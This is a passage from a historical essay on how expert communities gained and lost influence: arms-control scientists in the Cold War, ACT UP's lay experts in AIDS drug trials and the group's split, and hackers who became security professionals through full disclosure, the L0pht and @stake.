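The campaign against the Sentinel missile defence system combined expert and popular opposition. When scientists at Argonne National Laboratory learned that the Army planned to put interceptors near Chicago, they wrote fact sheets, gave talks and briefed reporters. Defence officials then came to explain the project and met an angry audience that already knew the arguments against it. Similar opposition elsewhere helped end the programme in March 1969, although Nixon then pursued missile defence in another form.

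### Adler's case for the experts

The political scientist Emanuel Adler gives the most favourable account of the experts' influence. In *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), he argues that an American epistemic community developed the theory of arms control and that governments eventually wrote it into a treaty. Nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders relied heavily on theories and models to form their expectations, which gave the people who supplied them unusual influence.

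In Adler's account, the first step was to study what would make nuclear war less likely between countries that remained enemies. Many of the scientists and strategists who did this came from MIT, Harvard and the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the Air Force. Albert Wohlstetter studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy bombers and missiles. Both sides have a reason to fire first in a crisis if their weapons are vulnerable, but neither gains by starting a war if the weapons can survive an attack. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how enemies could cooperate to keep such a balance stable.

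This reasoning led to the strange conclusion that limits on missiles depended on limits on defences. A country that can protect its cities from a weakened retaliation has less to fear from attacking first. Its rival will expect this and build more missiles to overwhelm the defence.

Second, the community became large enough to matter because its factions, despite many disagreements, shared rivals who thought the United States could fight and win a nuclear war. Some members favoured disarmament and accepted arms control as a temporary measure, while others cared mainly about making nuclear deterrence reliable.

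Third, the American government chose these ideas as its basis for negotiation. Members of the community served on the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) and in the Kennedy administration, where Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was sympathetic. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had come to believe that no defence could prevent enormous loss of life in a nuclear war.

The last step was to persuade the Soviet Union, whose scientists at first saw nothing wrong with defending their country against missiles. Gronlund attributes their change of mind partly to a smaller Soviet-American group that grew out of Pugwash in 1964, and partly to Garwin and Bethe's article. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which prohibited nearly all missile defences.

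Adler's account explains why two enemies agreed to leave their own people exposed, which military rivalry alone does not. It is less good at showing how much the ideas mattered compared with other causes. Angry residents had helped to stop Sentinel, effective defences were beyond the technology of the time, and both governments could save money by not building them. Even so, people have taken Adler's community as a model. *Linkpost*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it similar in many ways to the effective altruists and recommends the article to them.

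### Rubinson's case against the bargain

The historian Paul Rubinson reaches almost the opposite verdict. *Redefining Science* (Rubinson) argues that the government defined science as a strictly technical activity that served national security, and dismissed scientists who challenged nuclear weapons on moral grounds as "emotional" and unscientific. His dissertation, *Containing science*, describes how officials adapted to each kind of critic. They questioned the loyalty of some who made moral arguments, and answered technical objections by promoting scientists, such as Teller, who had technical arguments of their own. Sometimes they tried to take over the critics' case.

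Scientists also limited their own dissent. They believed their authority came from being objective and apolitical, so they had a professional reason to avoid saying that a weapon was wrong. Rubinson concludes that the government consistently defeated the scientists' dissent and that the Cold War ended for reasons unrelated to them.

The test ban fits much of this argument. Oppenheimer's committee made moral arguments against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and lost. By 1958 some of the same people were telling Eisenhower that a test ban would keep the United States ahead, and he listened. Perhaps they had learned to hide what they believed. They may also have chosen the argument most likely to persuade a president responsible for the country's defence, as any competent advocate would.

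"Consistent defeat" seems too strong if it covers the treaties of 1963 and 1972. But Rubinson judges scientists by whether they achieved disarmament, while Adler asks whether experts helped create arms control. The scientists could make the arms race safer without ending it.

### The Freeze and Star Wars

According to a review of *Redefining Science*, scientists who had lost favour for their moral arguments found a new audience in the popular movement of the 1980s. Randall Forsberg, a researcher on military policy, had drafted a call in 1980 for a nuclear Freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People could understand and support the idea without knowing how missile defences worked. The movement grew quickly after the Reagan administration, which said the Soviet Union believed it could win a nuclear war, began to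 plan for fighting one. In June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people marched to Central Park in New York, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution.

The nuclear freeze resolution was not binding, and no freeze followed. But the movement gave scientists a public that wanted their help. Frank von Hippel, by then chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, worked on how the United States and the Soviet Union could end nuclear tests and stop making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons.

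In March 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a missile shield that critics called Star Wars. Von Hippel thinks the announcement was partly a response to public concern. This time scientists combined technical and moral objections. When the programme began to offer research grants, one of its officials admitted that a grant to someone at MIT would help to sell the programme to Congress. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge to refuse the money, which 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed by May 1986. In 1987 the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional association, published a study that found the plan's directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, far from workable. President Clinton cancelled the programme in 1993.

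The outsiders also had their own access to Moscow. Soviet academicians who disliked Star Wars invited von Hippel and his colleagues to discuss how to end the arms race. Two years later Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and the Americans learned that these academicians were advising him. Physicists from the two countries then helped settle a dispute over how to measure underground tests, which had delayed ratification of a treaty since 1974. They proposed that teams from both countries measure the same explosions using both disputed methods. The governments did this in 1988 and ratified the treaty in 1990. This episode is hard to reconcile with Rubinson's claim that scientists had nothing to do with how the Cold War ended, although Gronlund, who worked on the boycott, and von Hippel are describing their own side's achievements.

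### Arms control in 2026

Most of the arms control they built has since gone. President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 so the United States could deploy missile defences. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. In 2023 Gronlund called it the only remaining arms control agreement between the two countries and said it was teetering. Russia suspended its participation that year, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Clinton signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but the US Senate refused to ratify it, and it has never entered into force. President Trump has ordered a new missile defence that would put interceptors in space.

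The experts have lasted better than the treaties. The Federation of American Scientists employs analysts who study photographs of bases and missiles to work out what governments have not announced, and it forms study groups of people from inside and outside government. Von Hippel helped found a research programme at Princeton and an international panel on nuclear weapons materials. These experts can still inform the public and train successors, but they have much less presidential backing than PSAC had in 1958, when the president wanted an agreement and asked the committee how to get one.

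### What became of openness, dissent and disarmament

The movement of 1945 valued open discussion. During the war, when the Army forbade policy talk, young scientists made appointments with senior physicists for the same hour so they could talk to each other in the waiting room. Ten years later, many of its leading members were writing secret reports for officials. Some of the earlier spirit survived at Pugwash and in the *Bulletin*, and students revived more of it during the Vietnam War.

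Dissenters did best when they had another employer. Garwin had IBM, and Bethe had a chair at Cornell. Charles Schwartz, a physicist at Berkeley, organized protests against weapons research. He had a summer office at a government-funded laboratory, which suspended him and never took him back. He kept his university post, but received a reprimand for requiring his students to promise not to use what he taught them for harmful purposes. Insiders also risked losing access to secret information. Oppenheimer kept his salary as director of an institute in Princeton, but he lost access to the secrets that had made his advice valuable.

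The scientists' aim also changed. In 1945 they wanted international control of atomic energy, but by the 1960s the most influential of them were trying to stabilize the competition between two large arsenals. This change began as a response to evidence. In a 1947 speech, Oppenheimer still praised the proposals for control, but said that Soviet-American hostility was destroying the basis for them. The new aim was also the one that governments would listen to, so it is difficult to tell how much the advisers adopted it because of what they had learned and how much because it helped them keep their access. Those who had accepted arms control as a temporary measure might have expected something to follow it. The scientists who still work towards complete disarmament, including von Hippel, have mostly done so from outside government.

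## How AIDS activists became lay experts, and why ACT UP split

AIDS activists began without the recognized expertise that atomic scientists kept even when officials withdrew their clearances. Few of the activists had scientific training, but they wanted a say in how researchers tested drugs on people who were dying. The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) began in New York in March 1987, and within about three years some of its members were discussing the design of drug trials with government statisticians. They had become lay experts, people without formal credentials whom credentialed experts accept as knowledgeable about a technical subject. Their standing gave them access to officials that other members lacked, and in 1992 the New York group split.

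### What a drug trial measures

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign patients to receive either a new treatment or a comparison, which is an existing drug or a placebo (a dummy pill). Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so if they are large enough, any later difference between them probably comes from the drug. Researchers choose in advance an outcome to count, called the endpoint. In AIDS trials this was usually death or an opportunistic infection, an illness that takes hold when the immune system fails. Researchers could not tell whether a drug worked until enough people had fallen ill or died, and activists accused them of requiring "body counts".

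A surrogate endpoint is a quicker measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, regulators may approve a heart drug because it lowers blood pressure, assuming that patients will benefit in the long run. For AIDS, the obvious candidate was the number of T cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. Susan Ellenberg, a statistician at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which ran the main government trials, saw that a drug might raise the count without helping patients live longer, even though a low count predicts that they will get worse. Activists pressed for surrogate endpoints anyway, because many people with AIDS would die before the slower trials ended.

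### How activists earned credibility

The sociologist Steven Epstein interviewed activists, researchers and officials to find out how people without credentials came to influence this research. Joubert's *The Construction of Lay Expertise* summarizes the four tactics Epstein identified: activists learned the language of medicine, presented themselves as the voice of patients, joined scientific arguments to moral ones, and took sides in disputes researchers were already having.

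The activists learned the researchers' language first because researchers would otherwise have had little reason to listen. At the international AIDS conference in Montreal in 1989, ACT UP's New York chapter handed out its own agenda for treatment research. Epstein (1996), in *Impure Science*, reports that Ellenberg wanted a copy but was almost afraid to approach the men in muscle shirts and earrings who had it. Many of her margin notes recorded her dismay at what the activists had misunderstood, but in others she wondered why her institute was not already doing what they proposed. With the consent of the institute's director, Anthony Fauci, she invited ACT UP and other community groups to join her working group of statisticians. David Byar, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, explained the logic of controlled trials to the activists until they understood it.

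Activists could also offer researchers the cooperation of patients. Trials failed when too few people enrolled or participants broke the rules. At one New York site, researchers screened 150 people with AIDS for trials of the drug ddI and found only three eligible. Researchers tended to see participants who broke the rules as bad subjects, but Rebecca Smith of ACT UP thought these participants had never really accepted the trial. She helped produce a booklet that explained what a trial was and what to ask before joining one. Fauci said the activists probably had a better feel than the investigators for which trials would work.

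It was less clear whether the activists spoke for patients in general. Donald Abrams, a gay AIDS researcher, asked what right the activists had to represent the gay community when he belonged to it too. Michelle Roland, an activist in San Francisco, later said she had represented activists, who were only a subset of people with AIDS. But ACT UP could bring angry crowds to a researcher's door, and Epstein thinks this helped convince the medical establishment that the activists spoke for people with AIDS in general.

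The moral and scientific arguments supported each other best on who could join a trial. In 1989 the Los Angeles Times reported that Black and Latino people made up 42 percent of adult AIDS patients in the United States but 20 percent of participants in the government's main trials. For people who injected drugs, the figures were 28 percent and 11 percent. Researchers had also routinely barred women of childbearing age until 1986, and many kept excluding them after the formal rule changed. Activists argued that this was unfair, since a trial might be a patient's only way to get a promising drug. It was also poor science, because doctors would not know how the drug worked in the people left out.

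Activists entered a dispute that was older than AIDS. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale expert on clinical trials, distinguished "fastidious" researchers from "pragmatic" ones. Fastidious researchers wanted similar patients and strict rules, to get a clean result. Pragmatic researchers wanted trials to include the messiness of ordinary medical practice, so that the result would help doctors treat their actual patients.

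Strict entry rules kept Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist who was going blind from a viral eye infection, out of a drug trial because he had already tried another drug, which had failed. Byar and other statisticians supported the pragmatic side, arguing that participants in a properly randomized trial could take other medicines without spoiling the comparison. Paul Volberding, a prominent AIDS researcher, described a trade-off: strict criteria made a trial more efficient, while broad ones made its results apply to more people.

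### What they changed

In October 1990, the New England Journal of Medicine published two articles that recommended much of what the activists had asked for. One was by Byar and other statisticians, the other by Thomas Merigan, a researcher in the government's trials. They called for broader entry criteria and for cooperation with patients' organizations in running trials, and Merigan added that no participant should go without treatment for opportunistic infections.

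Patients also gained access to experimental drugs outside trials through a programme called parallel track. Buyers' clubs, which distributed unapproved treatments, sold the drug ddC from basement laboratories. An organizer of one club estimated that as many as 10,000 people were taking it by late 1991. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, mostly tolerated the sales. Experts on trials complained that participants would have little reason to stay in a ddC trial, where they might be in the comparison group, if they could buy the drug cheaply nearby.

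Much of the enthusiasm for ddC came from T-cell counts, a surrogate endpoint. In 1990 researchers reported on 56 patients who took it with AZT, then the only approved drug against HIV. Patients on the higher doses gained about 120 T cells per cubic millimetre of blood, from a starting level below 100. The researchers had designed the study to find a safe dose and had no comparison group, but many patients and doctors began to treat the combination as the best available care. The FDA approved ddI in 1991 and ddC in 1992, relying heavily on T-cell counts, and required further studies to confirm that patients benefited. Activists also gained seats on government advisory committees, hospital review boards and drug companies' advisory boards.

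Activists do not deserve all the credit for the reforms to trials. Epstein notes that few of the reforms were new and that many were already standard in cancer research. Ellenberg said the activists wanted much the same things as the statisticians, who had been trying to persuade investigators for years. So the activists gave one side of a dispute among experts the support it needed to win, which is probably easier than persuading a profession that is united against you.

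The experts changed the activists too. ACT UP had condemned placebos in trials for deadly diseases, and Jim Eigo, one of its leading treatment activists, had seen no need for them. By 1991 he accepted that a short trial with a placebo was sometimes the fastest way to answer an important question. Martin Delaney, who led the San Francisco group Project Inform, ran an unofficial trial of a drug extracted from a Chinese cucumber. The trial had no placebo group, and two of its 42 participants fell into comas. Delaney defended its "real-world" conditions but admitted that finding answers took much longer than he had expected.

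### How access divided ACT UP

Most of New York's lay experts belonged to ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee. At first, their access and the other members' protests strengthened each other. Schneps Media's review of *Let the Record Show* (2021), a history of the New York chapter by former member Sarah Schulman, gives the example of Burroughs Wellcome, the maker of AZT. The company gave two of the treatment activists, Peter Staley and Mark Harrington, meetings and "a very nice lunch" because, Staley thought, it feared disruptive protests. When the talks failed to lower the price of AZT, activists got into the company's headquarters and later the New York Stock Exchange. Three days after the second protest, the company cut the price by 20 percent.

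The ACT UP members who put pressure on the company did not always benefit from the lunch meetings with it. The leading treatment activists were mostly white gay men, while a third of ACT UP's members had no health insurance and could not count on getting a new drug even after it was approved. One member, Agosto-Rosario, admired the treatment activists but noticed that they could get promising drugs earlier than others. He concluded that they were not very interested in helping poorer communities get care. Another member, Richard Elovich, asked Fauci why trials excluded people who injected drugs. Fauci replied that they could not be relied on to follow instructions. Elovich was enraged and told him that he was a recovered heroin addict himself.

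Women in ACT UP were the most outspoken critics. Before the 1990 international AIDS conference, Harrington and David Barr, another treatment activist, wanted to keep talking to the researchers, so they urged ACT UP to stop women from protesting at a plenary session. Members voted to do so. The women answered that excluding women made research scientifically invalid, an argument treatment activists had used themselves.

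Women also campaigned for four years to change the government's definition of AIDS, which omitted conditions common in women with HIV, such as cervical cancer. Without an AIDS diagnosis, a sick woman could not claim disability benefits. The government accepted a broader definition that took effect in 1993.

Some members proposed that ACT UP stop meeting officials for a time. Supporters thought the meetings had produced little for women and had made officials too comfortable. But a pause would have cut off the treatment activists' main way of getting results, and some of those activists were HIV-positive and had reason to think they would not live long.

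### Leaving, and what it cost

In January 1992, or June by some accounts, a dozen people left ACT UP to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG). Anyone who came to ACT UP's meetings could take part, but TAG chose its members by invitation. Robert Vázquez-Pacheco, a gay Black Nuyorican who worked on access to health care, was invited and found the group "unfriendly".

Barr defended the departure by arguing that ACT UP's meetings took too much time. Treatment activists had to win long, often bitter arguments there before they could pursue an agenda that was already succeeding, and they wanted to spend that time on research. But some of their critics had the same disease, and to them health insurance was just as urgent.

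Maxine Wolfe, a lesbian activist with roots in 1960s feminism, thought TAG's founders were self-serving and had betrayed ACT UP by separating medicine from politics. Kimberly Smith criticized both camps from the socialist left in *ACT-UP and the AIDS Crisis*, written in early 1993. She described TAG's founders as wealthy and influential people who had formed an invitation-only group, and she thought both camps had shut out people of colour. In her account, the treatment activists regarded the problems of people of colour as a separate matter, and those who organized around women's issues were often unwilling to work with groups that served women of colour.

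Schulman says she never took a side. She understands why women and others resented the treatment activists for "telegraphing a feeling of superiority and disrespect". But she points to the four years it took to change the definition of AIDS, and concludes that ACT UP could not have made the same progress on treatment if different people had represented it. Officials and executives listened to educated white men sooner than to women, poor people or drug users. Schulman's argument partly justifies the treatment activists' strategy, but it also implies that their expertise explains less of their success, since on her account others might have learned just as much science and still not been given meetings.

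She treats the split as the start of ACT UP's decline but is more cautious about what would have happened without it. She writes that a reunited ACT UP might have helped build a movement for universal health care, but that nobody can know.

### The saquinavir dispute

In 1994 Hoffmann-La Roche hoped to win fast approval for saquinavir on the basis of surrogate endpoints. Saquinavir belonged to a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors, which stop HIV from making working copies of itself. TAG asked the FDA to require larger trials first, which looked like a reversal because the same activists had once marched for "drugs into bodies". Other treatment activists, including some in San Francisco, objected angrily that people with no remaining options could not wait.

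One of the three questions for recognizing mission drift is whether a group has changed its aims or only its tactics. On saquinavir, TAG changed only its tactics. Its members still wanted people with AIDS to live longer, and fast approval had always been a means to that end. A drug that raised T-cell counts without extending anyone's life would not have achieved that. TAG's founders had narrowed their aims earlier, when they left ACT UP and gave up much of its work on insurance, housing and care.

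Another question is whether the change followed evidence or incentives, and there was new evidence. In 1989 American researchers stopped a trial of AZT in people with HIV but no symptoms, because those taking it were less likely to develop AIDS over a short period. British, Irish and French researchers thought the benefit might not last, so they continued a similar trial, called Concorde. In 1993 they reported that people who started AZT early had higher T-cell counts but did not live longer. A larger trial of AZT with ddC also disappointed those who had trusted the 56-patient study. Ellenberg had warned about exactly this failure, and activists who had promoted surrogate endpoints had good reason to change their minds.

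TAG also had incentives, because its influence depended on the respect of researchers and statisticians, many of whom preferred larger trials. Epstein says that learning to work with experts changes activists' culture, and members of TAG may have come to share the experts' standards partly by spending so much time with them. But asking for this delay lost TAG allies among other activists. It also did not please Hoffmann-La Roche, which stood to gain from a quick approval, so it is very unlikely that the drug industry had captured TAG.

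The last question, whether ACT UP's founders would have accepted the reasons, has no single answer because they disagreed with each other. Some would have said that a dying person has the right to take a chance on an unproven drug. Others had demanded better science from the beginning, and could reply that approving drugs nobody understood would leave patients guessing. The two positions conflict less if patients can get a drug through parallel track while a large trial continues, but patients who can already get the drug have less reason to join the trial and risk a placebo.

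The FDA gave saquinavir fast approval in December 1995, and two stronger protease inhibitors followed within months. Combinations that included such drugs sharply reduced deaths from AIDS. Opponents of delay could argue that waiting would have led to more deaths, while TAG could argue that its doubts about saquinavir had been reasonable, since the body absorbed very little of the drug in its original form. Whether or not TAG was right to change its position, the evidence from 1994 makes the change look much more like learning than capture.

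### Why Los Angeles declined without a similar split

The decline of ACT UP's Los Angeles chapter suggests that TAG's departure did not destroy the movement. Benita Roth, a former member, studied the chapter in *Anti-AIDS Activism in the 1980s and 1990s*. Between 80 and 100 people regularly attended its weekly meetings from early 1989 to mid-1992. Its Treatment and Data Committee never left, yet the chapter shrank over the same years as many others, and its last three members voted to close it in 1997.

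Roth attributes the chapter's decline mostly to local causes. The chapter exhausted itself in a long struggle with Los Angeles County over care for people who relied on public hospitals. Important leaders died, victories became rarer, and fewer people came. A dispute over whether to run a needle exchange divided the group more than anything its treatment committee did. Roth also doubts the common story that white men wanted AIDS drugs while women and people of colour wanted universal health care. Mark Kostopoulos, an HIV-positive founder of the chapter, campaigned consistently for universal care, and some women in the chapter did not want to work on women's issues.

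ACT UP New York had other troubles too. Kimberly Smith reported in 1993 that its meetings were drawing only about a hundred people, that key organizers had died and that many people of colour had left over differences about organizing. The group had survived an earlier departure, when members of its housing committee left to found Housing Works, which served homeless people with AIDS. Losing the treatment activists probably hurt more because they took much of the group's scientific knowledge and many of its contacts, but the group was already exhausted when they left.

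### After the split

ACT UP's early members were angry, held open meetings and were willing to argue about everything. TAG's members were still angry about bad research, but they did not hold open meetings. TAG became a lasting organization with paid staff, while ACT UP continued on a much smaller scale. The habit of learning the science spread to patients with other diseases, and in the early 1990s people with breast cancer and Lyme disease began to present themselves to researchers as informed participants.

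ACT UP's members disagreed loudly, but they could also avoid dissent. Small "affinity groups" planned protests in private, and when critics called one planned action racist, its organizers declared themselves an affinity group and went ahead. After the split, the treatment activists no longer had to persuade people without insurance that their priorities were right, and ACT UP's meetings lost the treatment activists' explanations of what a trial could and could not show. TAG's members were still willing to disagree with other activists, as the saquinavir dispute showed, but they now did so as members of a group they had chosen themselves.

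Research achieved more than most activists had expected. From 1996, people who could get the new drug combinations could hope to live for decades. But the work of making treatment affordable is unfinished, and many of the activists who argued for it died before the drugs made a difference. Schulman writes that by 2001, all but one of the HIV-positive women in ACT UP had died.

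## How hackers were hired as security professionals

Companies and the police knew that hackers understood computers but treated their skill as a danger, whereas AIDS activists had to convince researchers that they understood the science. *Anti-security*, by the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman and the researcher Matt Goerzen, notes that many of today's security professionals learned by breaking into phone and computer systems in the 1980s and 1990s, illegally but usually without malice. By the early 2000s, companies were paying people like them to break into the companies' own systems and report what they found.

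Goerzen and Coleman used archives and dozens of interviews in *Wearing Many Hats* to explain how hackers came to be hired as security professionals. They argue that hackers did much to make themselves employable by publishing flaws in commercial software, shaming the companies that had sold it, and finding more respectable names for what they did.

### Publishing flaws to get them fixed

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone misuse a computer system, for example to read another person's files. An exploit is a program or method that takes advantage of a vulnerability. In the early 1990s, the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University published warnings about vulnerabilities but often left out the details administrators needed to check their own systems.

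In November 1993, Scott Chasin started a mailing list called Bugtraq, where anyone could post the full details of a vulnerability. Goerzen and Coleman describe it in *From subversives to CEOs* as a trading zone where staff from NASA and universities talked to hackers with addresses at domains like crimelab.com. The hackers needed no credentials because other people on the list could run an exploit and see whether it worked, which isn't possible with a bioethicist's judgement.

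This practice became known as full disclosure. Its supporters said attackers already knew about many flaws, so secrecy mostly hurt the people trying to defend themselves. Opponents said publishing flaws also revealed them to attackers who had not known about them, and some compared the pressure on companies to extortion.

Hackers who reported flaws privately often achieved little, because companies dismissed the flaws as "theoretical". Microsoft became their main target. In March 1997, the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that copied the scrambled passwords from Windows NT, which Microsoft was marketing as a more secure alternative to Unix. Microsoft replied that this was not a security flaw and that customers should protect their administrator accounts. That summer, Microsoft employees met three of the company's loudest critics for dinner in Las Vegas. One called the dinner a good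 first effort, but another, Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, said he almost walked out because "they were so not getting it".

The campaign became more theatrical in 1998, when a group called the Cult of the Dead Cow released Back Orifice, a program that let people with little skill take control of someone else's Windows computer. The group wanted to embarrass Microsoft, but the program exposed the computers of Microsoft's customers.

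In 2002, Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority. The company hired some of its former critics, and one of them, Window Snyder, started a conference to bring hackers to the company. Goerzen and Coleman give the shaming campaign much of the credit for these changes. But Code Red and Nimda, two programs that spread by themselves through Microsoft software in 2001, had also done a lot of damage, and customers would have complained whatever hackers said.

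Hackers also changed how they described themselves. They began to call themselves security researchers and distinguished "white hats", who worked within the law, from "black hats", who broke it, with "grey hats" in between. Some dropped their online pseudonyms, known as handles, so that employers could connect them with their work. Demand for their skills grew with the dot-com boom, the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000, and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Goerzen and Coleman think hackers could take advantage of this demand because they had already established themselves as credible experts.

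A participant writing on the Shostack + Friends Blog called Goerzen and Coleman's history accurate, with one correction. They wrote that other people took up the problems of surveillance and threats to activists only later, but the cypherpunks, who promoted encryption and overlapped with the hackers, were already working on both in the mid-1990s. What people told the interviewers may also be somewhat biased, since those who did well in the industry have reason to remember their youth as public service.

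### Who gains from each way of disclosing

Full disclosure helps administrators who can act on the information immediately, and it gives the person who found the flaw a public reputation. It also helps attackers attack users who cannot protect themselves until the company releases a patch.

As companies became more willing to listen, they and the hackers worked out a compromise called coordinated disclosure. A hacker who finds a flaw tells the company privately, then publishes it after the company has fixed it, or if the company fails to take it seriously. Many researchers set a deadline, often 90 days. The company gets time to prepare a fix, its customers are less exposed, and the hacker still gets credit. But the arrangement depends on the hacker being free to publish, because otherwise a company could ignore the report, as Microsoft and others had done in the 1990s.

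In a bug bounty, a company pays hackers for reports of flaws in its products. Many people may test the products, but the company pays only those who find something, so a hacker can spend weeks searching and earn nothing. In return, hackers get permission to test, which reduces their risk of prosecution, and they can earn money without a degree or contacts. The company also sets the terms, and may pay only if the finder agrees not to publish the flaw.

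### The L0pht goes to Washington

The L0pht (pronounced "loft") was a group of hackers who shared a workshop in the Boston area. They had day jobs and paid the workshop's rent by selling T-shirts, software and email accounts. In 1998, an aide to Senator Fred Thompson visited them and invited them to testify about computer security. According to Decipher's *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2025), an oral history, they agreed on the condition that they could testify under their handles.

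On 19 May, seven men in suits introduced themselves to a Senate committee under names such as Mudge, Weld Pond, Kingpin and Space Rogue. Thompson asked whether the seven could make the Internet unusable nationwide within 30 minutes. Mudge said one of them could do it. CBS News reported that some experts thought the group's claims might be exaggerated. Space Rogue later said Mudge's answer was based on a real flaw in the system that directs traffic between networks, but that the group had already reported it and the equipment makers had fixed it.

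Their less famous argument was about money. Mudge said that companies sold insecure software because it was cheaper and they faced no liability (U.S. Senate hearing transcript, *S. Hrg. 105-609*). Weld Pond contrasted them with a bicycle-lock maker that promised up to $1,000 to customers whose bicycles were stolen. The other witness that day, the computer scientist Peter Neumann, warned that liability could backfire, because a company that admitted to a problem would have to do something about it.

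### From the workshop to @stake

The members wanted to do their research full-time, so they needed someone to pay their salaries. They almost made a deal with a consulting firm, Cambridge Technology Partners, and Mudge suggested first testing the firm's security, with its written permission. According to Decipher's *Nothing's Going to Last Forever* (2025), Kingpin got into the executives' voicemail by trying passwords like 1234, and the group heard how much the firm was willing to offer. The executives broke off the talks when they learned of this from the final report.

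In January 2000, the L0pht merged with @stake, a new security consultancy with $10 million from the investment firm Battery Ventures. In its press release, @stake (2000) called itself the industry's only independent provider of security services. Mudge said that @stake's "vendor neutrality" would let the L0pht stay true to its roots. He meant that @stake had no product of its own to push, as he also told Computerworld in *Hackers Are Your Friends*. But @stake still depended on its clients, some of which sold software.

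Other hackers accused the L0pht of selling out. Katie Moussouris, who later joined @stake, understood why people grieved for the purity of the craft, but she pointed out that commercial work had opened careers to so many people. Mudge thought that if the group stayed small, it would be the greatest garage band in the world, but only the neighbours would hear it. He accepted that a larger audience might get a slightly watered-down message.

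The group had hoped to continue its research exactly as before, but on a salary, which proved difficult. Weld Pond recalled that hardly anyone paid for research at the time, and he wondered whether they had wanted something impossible. Kingpin, who worked on hardware, said that they had a fully funded laboratory but that @stake never worked out how to make money from what they did there. The investors brought in a chief executive, who soon fired Space Rogue. The other members did not fight the decision, and Kingpin has since apologized to Space Rogue many times. Kingpin said that the L0pht's members joined @stake as a group but left individually.

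### Dan Geer's dismissal

@stake's chief technology officer was Dan Geer, a respected computer scientist who had not belonged to the L0pht. On 24 September 2003, he and six other experts published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. They argued that because so many computers ran Windows, a single flaw could expose most of them, much as one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop. They advised organizations to buy from several suppliers. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which Microsoft's rivals supported, released the report, though the experts said nobody had paid them to write it.

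Microsoft was an @stake client. On Thursday, @stake announced that Geer no longer worked there, and the accounts of what had happened soon conflicted:

- @stake said that Geer's last day had been Tuesday. According to Fisher (2003), in *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims*, its officials also said they had not known about the report until it came out, and they denied that Microsoft had put any pressure on them.
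- Geer said he learned on Wednesday that he had lost his job. That morning he had told reporters on a conference call that he worked for @stake but was giving his own opinions. He was surprised, because he had often said similar things in speeches and papers.
- Microsoft denied any part in his departure. But its spokesman told the Boston Herald that @stake had contacted the company late on Tuesday night to express disappointment with the report, as Fitzgerald (2003) reported in *Critique of Microsoft eyed in firing*. @stake's spokeswoman said she knew nothing about this.
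- An unnamed @stake official told Computerworld that the content of the report was not the issue. In a passage that Stormwalker (2003) quoted in *More on Dan Geer*, a mailing-list post, the official said it was about "ethics and respect for clients".

If Microsoft's spokesman was right, people at @stake knew about the report before it came out. No evidence shows that Microsoft asked for Geer's dismissal, but it may not have needed to. Geer told Fisher (2003), in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*, that a powerful company seldom has to pick up the phone. Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the report and a member of @stake's advisory board, also thought there had been pressure, though perhaps not open pressure.

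@stake's position deserves some sympathy, since few consultancies would want a senior officer to publicly call a client's product a danger to the country. But @stake had sold itself on its independence, and here it put a client ahead of an opinion that its own staff partly shared. Chris Wysopal, its director of research and development, agreed that a diversity of systems improves security but objected to how the report framed the point. Five years earlier, under the name Weld Pond, he had criticized software companies before the Senate.

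University researchers were cautious too. Geer had asked nine academics to sign the report, and none did. He said they all thought it "too hot for their position", because tenure protected their jobs but not their funding. One of them, Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, said he had other reasons for not signing, but he was appalled by Geer's dismissal. Geer's career recovered, and he later became chief information security officer at In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, but less famous employees had more to fear from following his example.

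### The hackers who did not want the jobs

In the early 2000s, some hackers organized against the new security industry under the name "anti-security". They opposed publishing any vulnerabilities because they thought companies used published flaws to frighten customers into buying protection. They also believed hackers should explore systems out of curiosity rather than for money or publicity. Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security* calls the movement's outlook aristocratic because many of its members thought that only underground hackers should know how to use such flaws.

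Some hackers encouraged others to break into the computers of well-known white hats, in a campaign called "pr0j4kt m4yh3m" after Project Mayhem in the film *Fight Club*. The attacks succeeded so often that professionals came to see being hacked as a rite of passage, but the security industry kept growing.

Full disclosure also had critics inside the industry. Marcus Ranum, who ran a security company, attacked it in a speech at the 2000 Black Hat conference. Weld Pond addressed his criticism in *Do security holes demand full disclosure?* InfoWorld's *Anti-hacking method of full disclosure under attack* (2000) ridiculed the idea of holding researchers liable for what others did with their findings, comparing it to blaming a steak knife maker for stabbings.

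The anti-security hackers were right that companies profited from fear. But keeping flaws secret, as they wanted, was worse for most people, because the few hackers who knew about a flaw could still exploit it and users couldn't fix it. Later activists kept the name but changed the argument. Around 2010, AntiSec, an offshoot of the activist network Anonymous, stole and published documents to expose surveillance by governments and companies. The hacker Phineas Fisher did the same to firms that sold hacking tools to governments. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has worked more conventionally, using the industry's testing methods on behalf of civil society. These activists and researchers asked whose security the experts were protecting, a question that people working for paying clients have less reason to ask.

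### Handles, conferences and certificates

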